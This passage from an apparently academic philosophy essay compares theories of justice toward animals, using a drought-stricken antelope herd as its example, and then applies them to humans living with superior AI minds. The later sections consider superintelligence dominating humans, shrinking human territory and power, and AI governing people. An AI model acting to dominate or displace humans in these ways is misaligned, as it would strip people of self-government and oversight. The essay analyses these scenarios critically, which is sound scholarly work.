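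Deckha would extend the idea to animals, so that a mother's care for her young counts as a political act. She thinks this would help persuade sceptics, who can hardly deny that animals look after their offspring. But a sceptic could agree that a cow cares for her calf and still deny that this is politics. Applying the word to more activities also makes it less useful for explaining why those who engage in them should share power.

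Her proposal is more useful as advice about what to notice. She points out that female mammals do most of the caregiving, and that parents may largely determine how young animals live. Somebody who represented the antelope only as a herd might miss that mothers with calves cannot reach a water point that adult males use easily. Paying attention to families would also expose a harm that farming industries conceal, the routine separation of mothers from their young. Deckha also suggests calling animals "bodyminded" rather than "minded", so that their claims do not seem to depend on how well they reason.

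### Owning a habitat

In *Animal Property Rights* (2015), the philosopher John Hadley argues that wild animals should have property rights in their territories, a form of protection that requires neither affection nor a history of harm. He argues that wild animals need their territory to meet their basic needs, that this interest is strong enough to support a right to use the territory, and that such a right is necessarily a property right. His argument doesn't depend on the animals having arrived first or worked the land, the two traditional philosophical accounts of how property begins. He also offers an indirect argument, that giving property to at least some species would protect natural environments.

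The animals' territory-marking would help determine the boundaries. Human guardians who know the animals would represent them whenever people decide how to use the land. For example, a guardian could represent kangaroos when a farmer wants to clear a field. Farmers' groups have strongly criticised the idea.

In *Zoopolis*, Donaldson and Kymlicka object that property rights protect animals too little. A bird's right to its nest is of little use if the nearby waterholes are polluted or tall buildings block its flight path, and many animals roam land they share with others. They also point out that European colonists were often willing to grant Indigenous peoples property but not sovereignty, and that this led to oppression.

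Hadley's guardians could partly answer the first point, because landowners often have rights against their neighbours. In many legal systems, people who own land along a river can sue someone upstream who cuts off their water, and the antelope's guardian could likewise sue the dam's builders. The comparison with colonialism is harder to answer, because governments can usually take private land for a public purpose if they pay for it, and an antelope can't use money.

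Property rights don't entitle the herd to help in a natural drought, since no one has taken or damaged its land. But Hadley argues separately that humans have a duty to aid wild animals in need, essentially the same duty they have to distant strangers with severe cognitive impairments. He would support helping the herd in both versions, for different reasons. Milburn has suggested that Hadley's proposal and Donaldson and Kymlicka's may be closer than either side thinks. Both would protect habitats and have humans speak for the animals. However, Hadley's property guardian asks a government to respect its own law, while Donaldson and Kymlicka's representative of a sovereign community can deny that the government has authority there.

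### Whether moral status itself comes from relationships

All these theories assume that the antelope have moral status and address what follows from it. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh (2025), in *A Relational Approach to Moral Standing*, question how philosophers establish that status. Philosophers usually name a property, such as sentience, that is sufficient for moral status, show that a creature has it, and conclude that the creature has moral status. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh call this the "properties approach". They ask how anyone knows which property is the right one, or whether another being has it, and they point out that people in power have often used such tests to exclude others.

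Gunkel and Coeckelbergh think people first live with others and treat some of them as mattering, and only then find properties that seem to justify this. Hardly anyone investigates whether a dog is sentient before becoming attached to it. Gunkel draws on the philosopher Emmanuel Levinas, for whom an encounter with another makes a moral demand on us before we know what the other is. Coeckelbergh emphasises that language and existing social relations shape how a being appears to us, and that declaring a being to have moral status helps give it that status. They intend the approach to cover ecosystems, robots and artificial intelligence as well as animals.

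Donaldson and Kymlicka base some duties on relationships, while Gunkel and Coeckelbergh also base moral status on them. Suppose a city builds a dam that harms a herd of antelope. A village that has watched the herd for generations might treat the animals as beings that matter, while the city has never considered them. Donaldson and Kymlicka would say that the city has wronged the antelope whether or not anyone there knows they exist. It is much less clear that Gunkel and Coeckelbergh can say this.

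Critics have accused the approach of relativism, since moral status could vary from one society to another. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh reply that moral status is still a social fact, which individuals cannot change by thinking differently. They describe their position as a kind of pluralism, in which societies share some norms but interpret them differently and have to keep renewing them together. This answers the worry that any view of moral status is acceptable, but it offers less to those whom a society has firmly agreed to ignore, because that agreement is also a social fact. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh want to criticise such exclusions as abuses of power, but it is hard to explain what makes them abuses without mentioning that the excluded can suffer.

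Suffering is a property, and several critics argue that properties re-enter relational theories in this way. Henrik Skaug Sætra, for example, says that how we relate to others depends on what they are like. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh respond that they never meant to abolish properties. They say properties still play a part as they appear to us within a relationship, but not as a test applied beforehand. This plausibly explains how people come to think that someone matters. It is weaker as an account of who does matter, because thirst is bad for an antelope whether or not anyone has met the animal.

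Coeckelbergh also co-wrote *Against AI welfare* (Dorsch, Coeckelbergh and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a guideline that uses "empirically identifiable features" to decide who is entitled to care, and gives living beings priority over machine learning algorithms. A guideline for distributing care need not be a complete theory of moral status, but this one looks like the kind of test that Gunkel and Coeckelbergh reject in their relational approach.

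### Equal interests, whatever the membership

Cochrane goes furthest in the other direction, with a cosmopolitan theory that gives equal weight to individuals' interests regardless of which community they belong to. He holds that all sentient animals have the same abstract rights to life, health and a secure place to live. These rights are prima facie, so other considerations can defeat them. Deciding what an animal can claim in a particular situation requires weighing all the interests at stake and the burden of protecting them.

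A wild gazelle's right to life, for instance, could in principle include protection from predators. It usually does not, because protecting gazelles would be very demanding and would deprive predators and scavengers of food. But sometimes the right to life does include such protection, as when whaling bans protect whales from human predators, or when pet owners put collars on their cats, which can often stop them from killing birds. Cochrane applies the same reasoning to health care, arguing that humans ought to drop a chemical into a waterhole if it would save wild animals from a slow and painful death without harmful side effects. He also suggests that wild animals may have a stronger claim to public health spending than many pets, because pets have owners who should pay.

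So the starving antelope have a claim to fodder and water in both versions, if the help would work and would not harm others disproportionately. The dam lets humans also help by releasing the water, but the animals' interest in eating was just as strong before anyone built it.

Cochrane's book *Sentientist Politics* (2018) proposes political institutions that would represent animals. He summarizes it in a symposium that also includes Milburn's response, in *Sentientist politics gone wild* (2020). In Cochrane's summary, humans and wild animals affect each other so deeply that they share political communities, with the animals as equal members. Humans would elect dedicated representatives for animals, perhaps through citizens' assemblies, and require them to spend time with the animals they represent. Power would be divided among overlapping local, national, regional and global bodies, depending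 on whom each decision affects.

Donaldson and Kymlicka reply that their real disagreement with Cochrane is about which interests individuals have. He suggests that a theory based on membership may reduce duties towards outsiders to charity, but they too believe in enforceable duties of justice across borders. Following the philosopher Avery Kolers, they contrast a right to move anywhere on earth with a "right to place", an equal right to possess some particular place. They argue that individuals have an interest in moving freely, but also in belonging to a community that can govern itself and keep up its way of life. A community cannot do this without control over who enters.

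They add that many human cosmopolitans have come to agree. "Rooted cosmopolitanism" holds that everyone matters equally wherever they live, and that belonging to a self-governing community matters to them. This is their best argument, because it starts from Cochrane's own premise. If equal concern means taking all of an individual's important interests seriously, it can itself be a reason to have boundaries.

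Donaldson and Kymlicka would say that the antelope, like the swift fox, would gain little from a right to roam and would lose the right to keep settlers off their land. In his later summary, Cochrane proposes to limit human expansion with "robust habitat rights" that fall short of sovereignty. If human convenience could not outweigh those rights, the two sides would differ little in practice over land. They would still disagree about who has authority when humans want to enter that land for the animals' own good.

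Donaldson and Kymlicka also defend giving domesticated animals more health care than wild ones. They argue that a public health scheme depends on members who follow safety rules and turn up for check-ups and inoculations. Domesticated animals can do this with help, but humans would have to trap, cage and train wild animals to include them. To the objection that pets have owners to care for them, they reply that children have parents, yet nobody proposes spending children's share of the health budget on wild animals. The comparison with children is effective, but the argument about cages works only against a comprehensive scheme. Humans could treat a waterhole, or leave fodder on the edge of the antelope's range for one bad season, without caging any animals.

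Milburn also presses Cochrane on what his ideal world would look like. Cochrane rejects massive intervention for now, but thinks justice requires humans to start exploring how to protect wild animals from hunger, disease and predators. Milburn argues that small, careful interventions are a sensible way to begin but leave open what a fully just relationship would be. One possibility he describes is the zoo that Donaldson and Kymlicka warn against. Another is altering animals' genes so that predators eat plants and prey have only a few young.

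Cochrane does not endorse either plan, and Milburn thinks he could object to the first on grounds of cost. But better technology might reduce cost and side effects, so a theory that limits help only by what is effective and proportionate could let one season's fodder eventually lead to permanent management. Cochrane could prevent this by giving great weight to an animal's interest in running its own life. In *Animal Rights Without Liberation* (2012), however, he argued that most animals have no interest in freedom for its own sake.

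### A characteristic life

Martha Nussbaum also begins with individuals, but her theory gives more reason to care about how an animal lives. In *Frontiers of Justice*, she extended her "capabilities approach" to animals. Capabilities are real opportunities to do and be what makes up a good life, such as eating well, moving freely, playing and forming attachments. Justice requires at least a minimum of each, and plenty of one does not make up for the lack of another. Which opportunities matter for an animal depends on how its species characteristically lives. An antelope needs room to run and the company of a herd, while an adult tiger needs a large territory and spends most of its time alone.

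In both versions of the drought, the antelope fall below the minimum for life and health, so they have a claim to help, regardless of who caused the shortage. But the approach limits what may count as help. If humans moved the antelope into pens and fed them well, the animals would survive but lose most of the opportunities their kind of life involves. This objection would hold even if the pens were cheap and perfectly safe. Where possible, humans should restore the grazing or the river and let the animals go on living as antelope.

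Nussbaum thinks humans have a large responsibility for wild animals. In *Justice for Animals* (2023), she calls the idea of a wild nature beyond human control a romantic fantasy, because humans now dominate the land, seas and air. If so, leaving antelope alone is a choice made by humans, who already control the animals' world. She also wants animals to have legal standing, so that human representatives can go to court for them.

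Nussbaum's approach runs into difficulty with predators, whose characteristic way of life involves killing other animals. In *Frontiers of Justice*, she tried to separate the exercise of a predator's abilities from the killing, citing the Bronx Zoo, which had given a tiger a heavy ball on a rope to play with in place of a gazelle. In the same book, she calls for "the gradual supplanting of the natural by the just", which Milburn describes as a notorious and deeply underdeveloped appeal.

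Donaldson and Kymlicka, drawing on the philosopher Simon Hailwood's critique of Nussbaum, argue that a theory of justice has to fit creatures as they are, or might plausibly become. Most people accept death in old age as a condition of human life, not an injustice that society should spend unlimited resources trying to abolish, and they concentrate on preventing early and wrongful deaths. Donaldson and Kymlicka would accept predation among wild animals in the same way for the foreseeable future.

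Nussbaum's defenders can point out that people also once regarded famine as inevitable, so we shouldn't treat every natural harm as permanent. This argument applies well to the drought, because feeding an antelope doesn't stop it from living as an antelope. It applies less well to predation, because a lion that never hunted would no longer have the life that Nussbaum's theory is meant to protect. The theory therefore seems to require either accepting the hunt or revising what counts as a lion's good.

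### The theories side by side

| Theory | What triggers a duty to help | What the stronger party must do | What it may not do | Whether the weaker party has a say |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donaldson and Kymlicka | Shared membership, harm by outsiders, or a disaster that overwhelms a community | Support fellow members; repair the harm it does to other communities and help them in disasters | Kill, exploit, displace or permanently manage wild animals | Yes: citizens help to shape shared rules, and wild animals run their own lives |
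| Palmer | Having harmed animals or made them vulnerable | Help those animals, where help would work | Harm any sentient animal without justification | No specific role |
| Care theories | A need that someone notices or has the job of noticing | Respond, and check how the recipient reacts | Ignore distress or refusal | Yes, through reactions that carers interpret |
| Hadley | Need for a territory; separately, dire need | Respect the territory and aid animals in need | Decide how to use the land without hearing the guardian | Only through human guardians |
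| Gunkel and Coeckelbergh | An encounter or social relationship | Respond, and take responsibility for how it responds | Assume that a fixed list of properties settles who matters | It depends on the relationship |
| Cochrane | An important interest that others can protect effectively and proportionately | Weigh all interests impartially and assist | Discount interests because they belong to outsiders | Through elected human representatives |
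| Nussbaum | Falling below the minimum for a characteristic life | Secure that minimum | Make up for one missing capability with more of another | Through its own choices, and human representatives in law |

The theories mostly agree that the people who dammed the river should help. They disagree more about the natural drought, where Palmer permits people to do nothing and Donaldson and Kymlicka ask whether the herd can cope. They disagree further if the starving animals are predators. Palmer discusses a proposal to feed polar bears in autumns when the sea ice forms too slowly for them to hunt. If humans owe the bears a remedy for climate change, feeding them is one way to provide it. But someone who wants only to reduce total suffering also has to count the ringed seals that the surviving bears will kill. Cochrane would have to count the seals too, though his theory is about rights and not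 simply totals.

Help can also endanger the animals it is meant for. Conservationists sometimes propose moving a threatened species to a cooler habitat, although many of the first animals moved may die. Palmer observes that people whose main aim is to save the species could accept those deaths if the later population thrived. Donaldson and Kymlicka could not, because the move would violate those animals' basic rights. Humans have a duty to repair the harm they caused, but they may not use some of its victims to do so. Donaldson and Kymlicka could permit the move only if staying was so dangerous for those same animals that the risk was worth taking for their own sake.

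It also matters whether outsiders can tell if the stronger party has done its duty. The owners of a dam have a motive to deny that it caused the herd's hunger, but outsiders can measure the river above and below it. Outsiders would find it much harder to check a claim that helping would be ineffective or disproportionate, especially if only the people making it understood the ecosystem. So a duty based on causing harm is easier to enforce than one based on weighing every interest, though it provides less help to the victims of a natural drought.

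## Can minds of unequal ability be political equals?

Bauböck thinks humans and animals can have a relationship of respect but not political equality, because their abilities differ too much. The owners of a dam may be far richer than the farmers downstream, but both can vote for the legislature that writes the water law. Antelope cannot vote and could not be taught to. Humans will always write the laws that affect them, even if those laws treat them well.

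### Equals as authors of law

In his 2026 response to Donaldson and Kymlicka, Bauböck separates inclusion from equality. The sociologist T. H. Marshall took membership in a society as given and asked what would make its members equals. He concluded that in a market economy, equality required extensive social rights as well as civil and political ones. Donaldson and Kymlicka mostly ask who should belong. Bauböck suspects that they lack an account of how the new members could be equals.

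He looks for this equality in lawmaking. Citizens of capitalist countries differ hugely in wealth, yet they are political equals because they jointly make the laws that bind them. States also differ hugely in power, but they are equals in making international law, which they do through agreements and established practice. Workers, women and minorities fought for citizenship partly to protect their interests and partly to take part as equals, and people came to see their equal participation as a condition of legitimate laws.

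Wild animals could not take part in making international law. Bauböck agrees that states should leave wild communities alone, and he rejects making this conditional on how those communities treat their own members. But states would make the treaties that Donaldson and Kymlicka imagine for protecting wild animals' habitats, and international institutions would monitor them.

Bauböck accepts that, within a country, humans and domesticated animals can share decisions face to face in an agora such as a farm sanctuary. But holding office or sitting in a citizens' assembly takes knowledge and skills that no one is born with. A society can teach these to its human members but not to cows.

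Donaldson and Kymlicka concede that the agora would be only one part of a democratic system. Bauböck replies that people who vote for a city council also vote for a national parliament, so they have equal power at every level. Animals would take part only in the smallest bodies, and a parliament that excluded them would decide how much autonomy those bodies had. A sanctuary might let a cow choose her own herd, but a national law on livestock disease could still require the staff to kill her. This objection is the most important step in his argument because it applies however well the agora works.

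Donaldson and Kymlicka might respond by making the higher institutions more like the agora. Bauböck thinks this would be dangerous, because formal, impersonal institutions restrain populist leaders who stir up emotions and claim a direct personal bond with the people. He also wants to preserve legislative equality among states, which he thinks they need to cooperate on peace, climate change and the risks of artificial intelligence. These are good reasons to keep parliaments and courts, but they are not reasons against adding to them, since a parliament with special representatives for animals would be just as formal as one without.

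Bauböck's favourite part of the theory is the commons. Because its residents share a place but not a society, its government does not claim to represent their common will, and nobody has to be an equal member. Denizens need not have authorised the government that protects them. Bauböck would not accept this arrangement among humans, because he thinks humans who share a territory need a shared citizenship. He says withholding full citizenship from Indigenous peoples would be a terrible injustice, even where they have their own territories.

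But the commons removes only the expectation of equality. A city council that grants coyotes the right to stay could still take it away, even if the council means well. A benevolent superior mind that governed humans could do the same with the rights it granted them.

### The capacity contract

Kymlicka and Donaldson had already argued with Bauböck about ability in their chapter of his *Democratic inclusion*. They criticise what the political theorist Stacy Clifford calls the "capacity contract", the assumption, built into institutions, that only those who can reason about politics have political standing, and that they rule everyone else. Kymlicka and Donaldson trace this assumption back to Aristotle, who held that speech makes humans political because it lets them discuss what is just and unjust, while other animals' voices express only pleasure and pain.

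Kymlicka and Donaldson would first ask who belongs to a society and then find ways for every member to have a say. They argue that defenders of the capacity contract misuse the idea of self-government, because a right to govern oneself cannot justify ruling others. If people who can deliberate formed a chess club and ran it by debate, they would govern only themselves. But when they alone control a state, they also govern children, people with severe cognitive disabilities and domesticated animals.

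Kymlicka and Donaldson also object that any threshold would be arbitrary, because abilities vary by degree. A state might pay for Braille and hearing aids to help some citizens take part in politics, yet make no effort for people just below the line. They add that people who benefit from the contract tend to play down what the excluded contribute. They compare these people to opponents of women's suffrage, who said women already had an honoured position and would lose it by becoming voters.

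Bauböck replies by distinguishing the citizenry from the demos. The citizenry includes everyone who belongs to the political community, even newborn babies. The demos consists of those who may vote and stand for office, and they act as trustees for the other citizens. He thinks the state should still help people below the threshold participate as far as they can and want to. But voters, in his view, must be able to understand what candidates stand for, or they could not hold the government to account. He says rulers can never be trusted the way young children have to trust their parents.

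Accountability is a better justification for democracy than self-government, because an accountable government is safer for people who cannot vote as well as for those who can. But it protects non-voters only if voters care about them. Voters have reason to care about children, since they were all children once and many have children of their own, but most voters eat animals. If nobody should trust rulers without a check on their power, it is hard to see why animals should have to depend on an electorate that benefits from killing them.

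Bauböck takes this danger seriously for humans. He would let people with cognitive disabilities keep the vote by default and also give them ombudspersons, because they are a marginalised minority. He also likes the political theorist David Owen's proposal to give adults a second vote to elect representatives for children. Both measures would protect people less able to defend their interests, and a legislature could set up something similar for animals. The trustees would have to be human, so they would become more answerable to one another but still not to the animals.

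Bauböck counts babies as citizens, so he needs grounds other than ability for excluding cows, and he offers three. First, animals already have a claim to have their interests considered and to equal protection of the law, so he cannot see what the title of citizen would add. Second, human political communities have always defined their membership in relation to other human communities and across human generations. Third, humans' autonomy and well-being depend largely on belonging to a democratic polity, and he doubts that domesticated animals have a similar interest in political membership.

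Kymlicka and Donaldson point out that states regulate domesticated animals more closely than they regulate people, so a cow clearly has a stake in the law. Her stake in democracy is less clear, because a king who banned slaughter would protect her just as well as a parliament that did, and the next government might lift the ban in either case. For those who cannot vote, how hard it is for rulers to change the law matters more than whether those rulers are elected.

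### Evidence of politics among animals

Donaldson and Kymlicka also argue that animals are competent at politics, by a standard that does not require abstract reasoning. They take the philosopher Bernard Williams's "first question of politics" to be whether a society resolves its disagreements through peaceful cooperation or through violence. In her conversation with Meijer, Donaldson said that a group succeeds when its members feel they belong and willingly follow its practices, even if they contest particular rules. The group need not be just or equal to succeed, and she argued that outsiders should still respect this achievement and not impose their own rule.

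Many animals cooperate in complex ways. Meijer mentions greater anis, birds of the cuckoo family whose unrelated adults raise their young together and meet during the day in inward-facing circles. Donaldson and Kymlicka describe stable hunting partnerships between coyotes and badgers. These examples show coordination, but people who doubt that animals have politics will want evidence that a group's customs can change while its genes and surroundings stay the same.

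In *Peace Lessons from an Unlikely Source*, the primatologist de Waal (2004) describes an experiment in which he and a colleague kept young rhesus macaques, which are quarrelsome, with the more tolerant stumptail macaques for five months. The rhesus monkeys learned to make peace after fights about as well as the stumptails did. After the researchers separated the two species, the rhesus monkeys still reconciled and groomed after fights three times as much as rhesus monkeys typically do. The stumptails were dominant in the mixed groups, so in this case the weaker animals learned peaceful habits from the stronger ones.

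The best-known evidence from the wild comes from Forest Troop, the baboon troop that Sapolsky and Share (2004) describe in *A Pacific Culture among Wild Baboons*. The troop lived near a tourist lodge in Kenya's Masai Mara reserve. In the early 1980s the lodge greatly expanded an open rubbish pit, and some of the males began going there at dawn to compete with another troop for food. Infected meat in the pit caused an outbreak of bovine tuberculosis, which killed every Forest Troop male that fed there (46 per cent of the troop's adult males) and no other members of the troop. Sapolsky and Share found that the dead males had been more aggressive than the survivors but no higher in rank on average, although Donaldson and Kymlicka describe them as high-ranking despots.

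Males leave their birth troop at adolescence, and by 1993 every adult male in Forest Troop had arrived after the outbreak. Sapolsky and Share observed the troop from 1993 to 1996 and compared it with the same troop in 1979–82 and with Talek Troop, about 50 kilometres away, in 1993–98. The data covered 19 Forest Troop males from the earlier period, 10 from the later one and 31 males from Talek Troop.

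The later Forest Troop still had a dominance hierarchy, as stable as those in the comparison troops, and its males fought about as often. But high-ranking males picked on low-ranking ones less, and males attacked females less. Males and females also groomed each other more than in Talek Troop. Low-ranking males had raised levels of stress hormones in the earlier Forest Troop but not in the later one. An anxiety-inducing drug affected low-ranking males in Talek Troop but not in Forest Troop.

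Sapolsky and Share then asked how newcomers picked up these habits, using five males who joined Forest Troop and twelve who joined the comparison troops. Both groups of newcomers attacked females equally often, so gentler males had probably not sought out Forest Troop. But Forest Troop's females groomed newcomers sooner and sat closer to them. The troop also had about two females for every male, which alone could have made life calmer, so the researchers checked five earlier studies of troops with at least that ratio. Those baboons behaved like the comparison troops.

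This is strong evidence for a single troop, but the samples are small, and for seven years after 1986 the researchers only counted its members. De Waal comments that one study without an experiment can hardly settle how new males picked up the custom. Sapolsky and Share think newcomers either copied the resident males or relaxed because the females did. They warn that the custom might collapse if many males arrived at once or if one newcomer exploited the others' tolerance.

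The study gives less support to Donaldson's claim that the baboons judged the new order better and acted on that judgment as a group. Sapolsky and Share found no sign that females were friendlier to newcomers who had just behaved well, or cooler towards those who had just been aggressive. If the females were defending an order they preferred, they would probably have treated the two differently. A custom can outlast its founders without anyone trying to preserve it, as many human customs do. Cochrane is also sceptical, because violence is routine in many animal communities and he doubts that animals accept authority in Williams's sense.

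Bauböck can accept this evidence, since he already agrees that animals are political beings. Forest Troop's history even illustrates his point about higher institutions. A lodge's decision about its rubbish led to the deaths of almost half the adult males and transformed the troop's social life. The baboons could not have taken part in that decision, however well they governed themselves.

### Why would humans accept the burdens?

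If animals cannot write or enforce laws, the laws that protect them will last only as long as humans support them. Cochrane's question about legitimacy therefore matters a great deal, because the new polities would need the acceptance of the humans who would lose from them, such as people who live by hunting or fishing.

Following Williams, Cochrane calls an authority legitimate when those subject to it "somehow accept" it. Legitimacy in this sense is different from justice, since abolition was just even though many slaveholders never accepted it. But a government that most of its human members rejected would find it very hard to protect animals, so Cochrane is right to treat acceptance as a separate problem.

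Cochrane's solution is solidarity, a sense of shared fate that makes people willing to sacrifice for one another. Some theorists think solidarity has to be mutual, which would exclude most animals because they cannot knowingly make sacrifices for humans. Cochrane answers that people feel solidarity with strangers who share their class or religion. He adds that children and seriously disabled people also had to rely on others to campaign for them, and most people now accept them as full members of society.

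The example of class and religion is not very convincing, because a worker who supports a strike in another city may never meet the strikers but can still hope for their support in return. Children and disabled people are a better comparison, though most voters have loved someone in one of these groups or can imagine belonging to one themselves. Gratitude might partly replace reciprocity for domesticated animals, whose labour helped build human societies, but it would do little for wild animals such as coyotes.

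Cochrane suggests several ways to encourage solidarity. People could stop calling an animal "it", and artists could help them imagine a society that includes animals. He cites ecofeminists, who argue that modern life suppresses a natural inclination to identify with animals, for example by hiding farms and slaughterhouses from view. He also concludes that all moral agents should become political activists, based on John Rawls's principle that everyone has a duty to help create just institutions.

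He also wants institutions to help, because laws shape people's attitudes as well as reflecting them. But voters would have to support the first laws before those laws could change their attitudes. Reformers could begin with measures that require little of most people, such as rescuing pets in disasters, and hope that each one makes the next easier to accept. However, people who willingly rescue dogs may keep eating pigs, as most dog owners do now.

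### Resistance or majority support

Cavalieri, in *Politics with Animals*, doubts that peaceful cooperation is the right starting point. She points to a 26-storey building in China designed to slaughter a million pigs a year and asks how anyone could call what happens there a relationship. She prefers the philosopher Jacques Rancière's idea of politics as dissensus, in which those who have been wronged make the wrong public and reject the existing order.

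On this view, animals already practise politics inside human society. Cavalieri describes newly confined cows that try to hold back milk for their calves, overworked horses that rebelled in mines, and captive orcas that held trainers at the bottom of the tank until the trainers died. A bull named Ratón, forced to perform for years at fiestas around Valencia, fatally gored several people. Humans can join these struggles by sheltering animals that escape, preventing the punishment of those that fight back, bringing court cases and explaining what the resistance means.

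This account depends on how one interprets the animals' behavior. A cow that holds back her milk clearly wants something the farmer is denying her, but it is much less clear that she is rejecting a social order. Cavalieri's practical advice applies either way, because an animal's fight to get out of a slaughterhouse is a good reason to help it escape, whether or not it rejects the system that put it there.

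Bauböck calls Cavalieri's position understandable but unproductive. Humans are so powerful that, short of a collapse of human institutions or human extinction, animals' lives can improve only if democratic majorities vote for radical change. He thinks a vision of sharing the planet peacefully is more likely to win those votes than resistance that sets animals' interests against human ones.

Cavalieri provides some evidence for his view when she quotes the philosopher Steve Sapontzis, who noted that people brand sharks and bears that attack humans as monsters and hunt them down in revenge. She also admits that resistance has rarely brought down an oppressive system, but she hopes it will disrupt the system, stir the consciences of people who have not taken sides and bring them into the struggle. This would be one way to build the majority that Bauböck wants, and escapes seem much more likely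 to achieve it than gorings.

Bauböck's strategy also has a weakness, because the majority benefits from the present arrangement and has little reason to find out how it harms animals. A cow that breaks out of a slaughterhouse can make some of them notice. But she cannot bargain or threaten to escape again, and the people who catch her decide what happens to her next.

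## What would each status give humans who live with superior minds?

Humans living with superior minds could be as powerless as a cow that has escaped from a slaughterhouse, but unlike the cow, they could say exactly what they wanted. The terms on which they live with those minds could therefore be worked out in more detail than is possible for animals. Donaldson and Kymlicka have not done this, and nobody else seems to have published a version of their theory that gives its three statuses to humans as the weaker party. Any such version is an inference from what they say about animals, and it leaves open whether humans would have a sound claim to these terms and whether superior minds would keep to them.

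Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue in *Artificial Persons* (2026) that an AI system could be a person, even without sentience, if it had the two capacities John Rawls required of citizens, for a sense of justice and for a conception of the good. They think no current system has them. If such persons existed, humans might live with them under one constitution, or the two groups might be governed by a "law of peoples", Rawls's term for justice between societies. Kymlicka used the same phrase in his GBS Schweiz interview for the rules he wants between humans and wild animals. A shared constitution resembles citizenship and a law of peoples resembles sovereignty, but neither is much like denizenship.

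Other writers don't use Donaldson and Kymlicka's three statuses when they ask how superior minds would regard humans. Risse (2023), in *Moral Status and Political Membership*, distinguishes a "slow and relatively harmonious" arrival of AI in human life from a "fast and radical" one. In the slow version, humans have to decide what standing to give machines. Risse asks whether taking part in politics requires some capacity beyond intelligence and self-consciousness, and draws on what people say about animals. In the fast version, he asks what moral status superintelligences might see in humans. Similarly, Chesterman (2026) suggests that if superintelligence arrives, legal personality may depend less on how sophisticated machines are than on whether humanity can preserve its "moral and institutional sovereignty".

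### Sorting humans by relationship

Different humans would probably have different statuses, because status depends on present social and geographic entanglement, not on species. People who worked with superior minds under common rules would share a society with them and be citizens. People who lived nearby but kept to a human economy, much as the Amish keep apart from wider society, would be denizens. A region that superior minds had never entered would govern itself. People could also move between statuses more easily than animals can. Since Donaldson and Kymlicka give domesticated animals a right to leave, human citizens would presumably have one too.

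Humans could also share a society with superior minds while living far away from them, as people already cooperate with AI systems in distant data centres. No group of animals shares a society with humans in this way. By the logic of the newer theory, these humans would be citizens of the joint society, but they would have no special say over the land and water around the data centre. That say would belong to whoever lived there.

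Whatever their status, humans would keep the same basic rights as every other sentient creature.

### Governing a human territory

Self-government would give humans a territory where they made and enforced their own laws. Superior minds would not be allowed to settle there, take its resources or pollute it from outside. Kymlicka says in the GBS Schweiz interview that sovereignty also protects a people from becoming a client state and gives it a secure position from which to bargain over trade, travel and aid. Wolves can make little use of that position, but humans could read a treaty, ask for changes and protest if the other side broke it.

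In return, humans would give up any say over what happened beyond the border. They would have no vote on how superior minds used the Moon, just as wild animals have none on how humans run Toronto. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) expects that AI that can do research will speed up technology enormously and may start a race for resources in space. It recommends starting work now on the law governing claims to those resources, and argues that agreements to share power are feasible only if people work on them before the speed-up. If that is right, humans who wanted more than a homeland would have to secure it early.

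The border might be generous to humans. Applied to superior minds, Donaldson and Kymlicka's ban on further human expansion would keep them out of places where humans already live. If superior minds also respected wild animals, they could not take the deserts, the Arctic or the oceans either. They would have to use land that humans agreed to give up, or go somewhere with no sentient inhabitants.

A territory can still shrink without anyone deciding to abolish it. Donaldson and Kymlicka explain that animals have survived between Algonquin Park and the Adirondacks partly because the land is too rugged to farm, but that has not deterred planners from proposing a railway there. A human territory might similarly be safe while superior minds had no use for it, then lose one strip to a cable and another to a power line, with each loss seeming too small to fight over.

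Humans granted self-government could also end up being governed by superior minds. A superior mind that knew how to prevent most of the tens of millions of human deaths each year might apply Horta's argument about failed states to the human world. Under Kymlicka's rule for wild animals, it could offer a cure and leave, but it could not permanently take over feeding and housing people.

Two of Kymlicka's other points would also protect humans. He judges intervention by its effect on the animals now alive, so superior minds could not justify managing humans by raising a generation that liked being managed. He also says that people know much about how animals suffer but little about what makes their lives go well. Superior minds might likewise be able to measure every pain in a town without understanding why its residents would rather run it themselves, even if someone else would do it better.

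Humans' refusals would also be clearer than animals'. A gazelle that runs from a helper may only be frightened, but a town council that turns down an offer in writing leaves much less doubt that it means to refuse.

### Living beside an economy that humans do not run

Denizenship, as Donaldson and Kymlicka (2013) describe it, combines elements of the other two statuses. Human denizens would have protection from violence and a secure right to stay where they lived. Superior minds would also have to share risks fairly with them, so they could not run dangerous vehicles through a human neighbourhood to save a little time.

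Human denizens would lose a lot. Like the coyotes of Kingston, they might live in a city designed for others, with traffic and markets suited to minds that think much faster than theirs. They would have no claim to a job, a hospital or an explanation. They might also face some equivalent of hazing, such as a painful noise that drove them away from a power station. If superior minds restricted housing to keep the human population small, they would be applying the policy that *Zoopolis* proposes for rats, but with less justification, because people can discuss the problem and agree to limits of their own.

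Some advocates of legal freedoms for AI systems think a great loss of human power would be acceptable if it came about peacefully. Humans' share of wealth and decision-making would shrink, but the economy might grow so much that individuals would be better off. Landowning aristocrats similarly lost their dominance during the Industrial Revolution, while many of them prospered by investing in industry. This proposal offers humans more than denizenship does, because humans and AI systems would live under a common legal system, though humans might have very little influence over its laws.

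The comparison with aristocrats is only partly reassuring. An aristocrat who lost political influence could still go to court and understand a railway company's accounts, and his grandchildren could become engineers. But humans might own shares in an economy that none of them could understand, under property laws that other minds wrote and enforced.

In *Friendly AI will still be our master*, Sparrow draws on the philosopher Philip Pettit to argue that a superintelligence dominates humans as long as it has the power to interfere in their choices without regard to their interests. This would be true even if the superintelligence was kind and everyone was comfortable, because "the pets of kind owners are still pets". On this view, humans would be unfree if superior minds could cancel their right of residence, even if they never did. They would also be unfree under a treaty or constitution that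 only superior minds could enforce. Denizens would be especially exposed because they would have the fewest official ways to object.

Neglect is the more likely failure here. If the wells ran dry and the roads became too dangerous to cross, human residents would leave without being evicted. But if superior minds noticed that their machines kept injuring people, they might start to rule people, fencing them in instead of slowing down the machines. Kymlicka rejected a safe cage for the sparrow in his back yard, and human denizens could reject one on the same grounds.

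### A share in a joint society

Citizenship would give humans much more. Superior minds would have to design schools, hospitals, labour law and public space for humans as well as themselves, and let humans help with the design, as Donaldson and Kymlicka ask humans to do for domesticated animals. But humans would lose sole control of the law and could be in the minority on matters they cared about.

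Reasoning better would not give a superior mind higher standing as a citizen. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar explain that Rawls treated his two capacities as thresholds, so differences in ability above them don't affect a person's standing. But they doubt that human and artificial persons should have identical rights, because the two would differ in what makes them the same individual over time, what they need to keep existing and why they cooperate. They tentatively favour working out afresh what each kind of person would owe the other.

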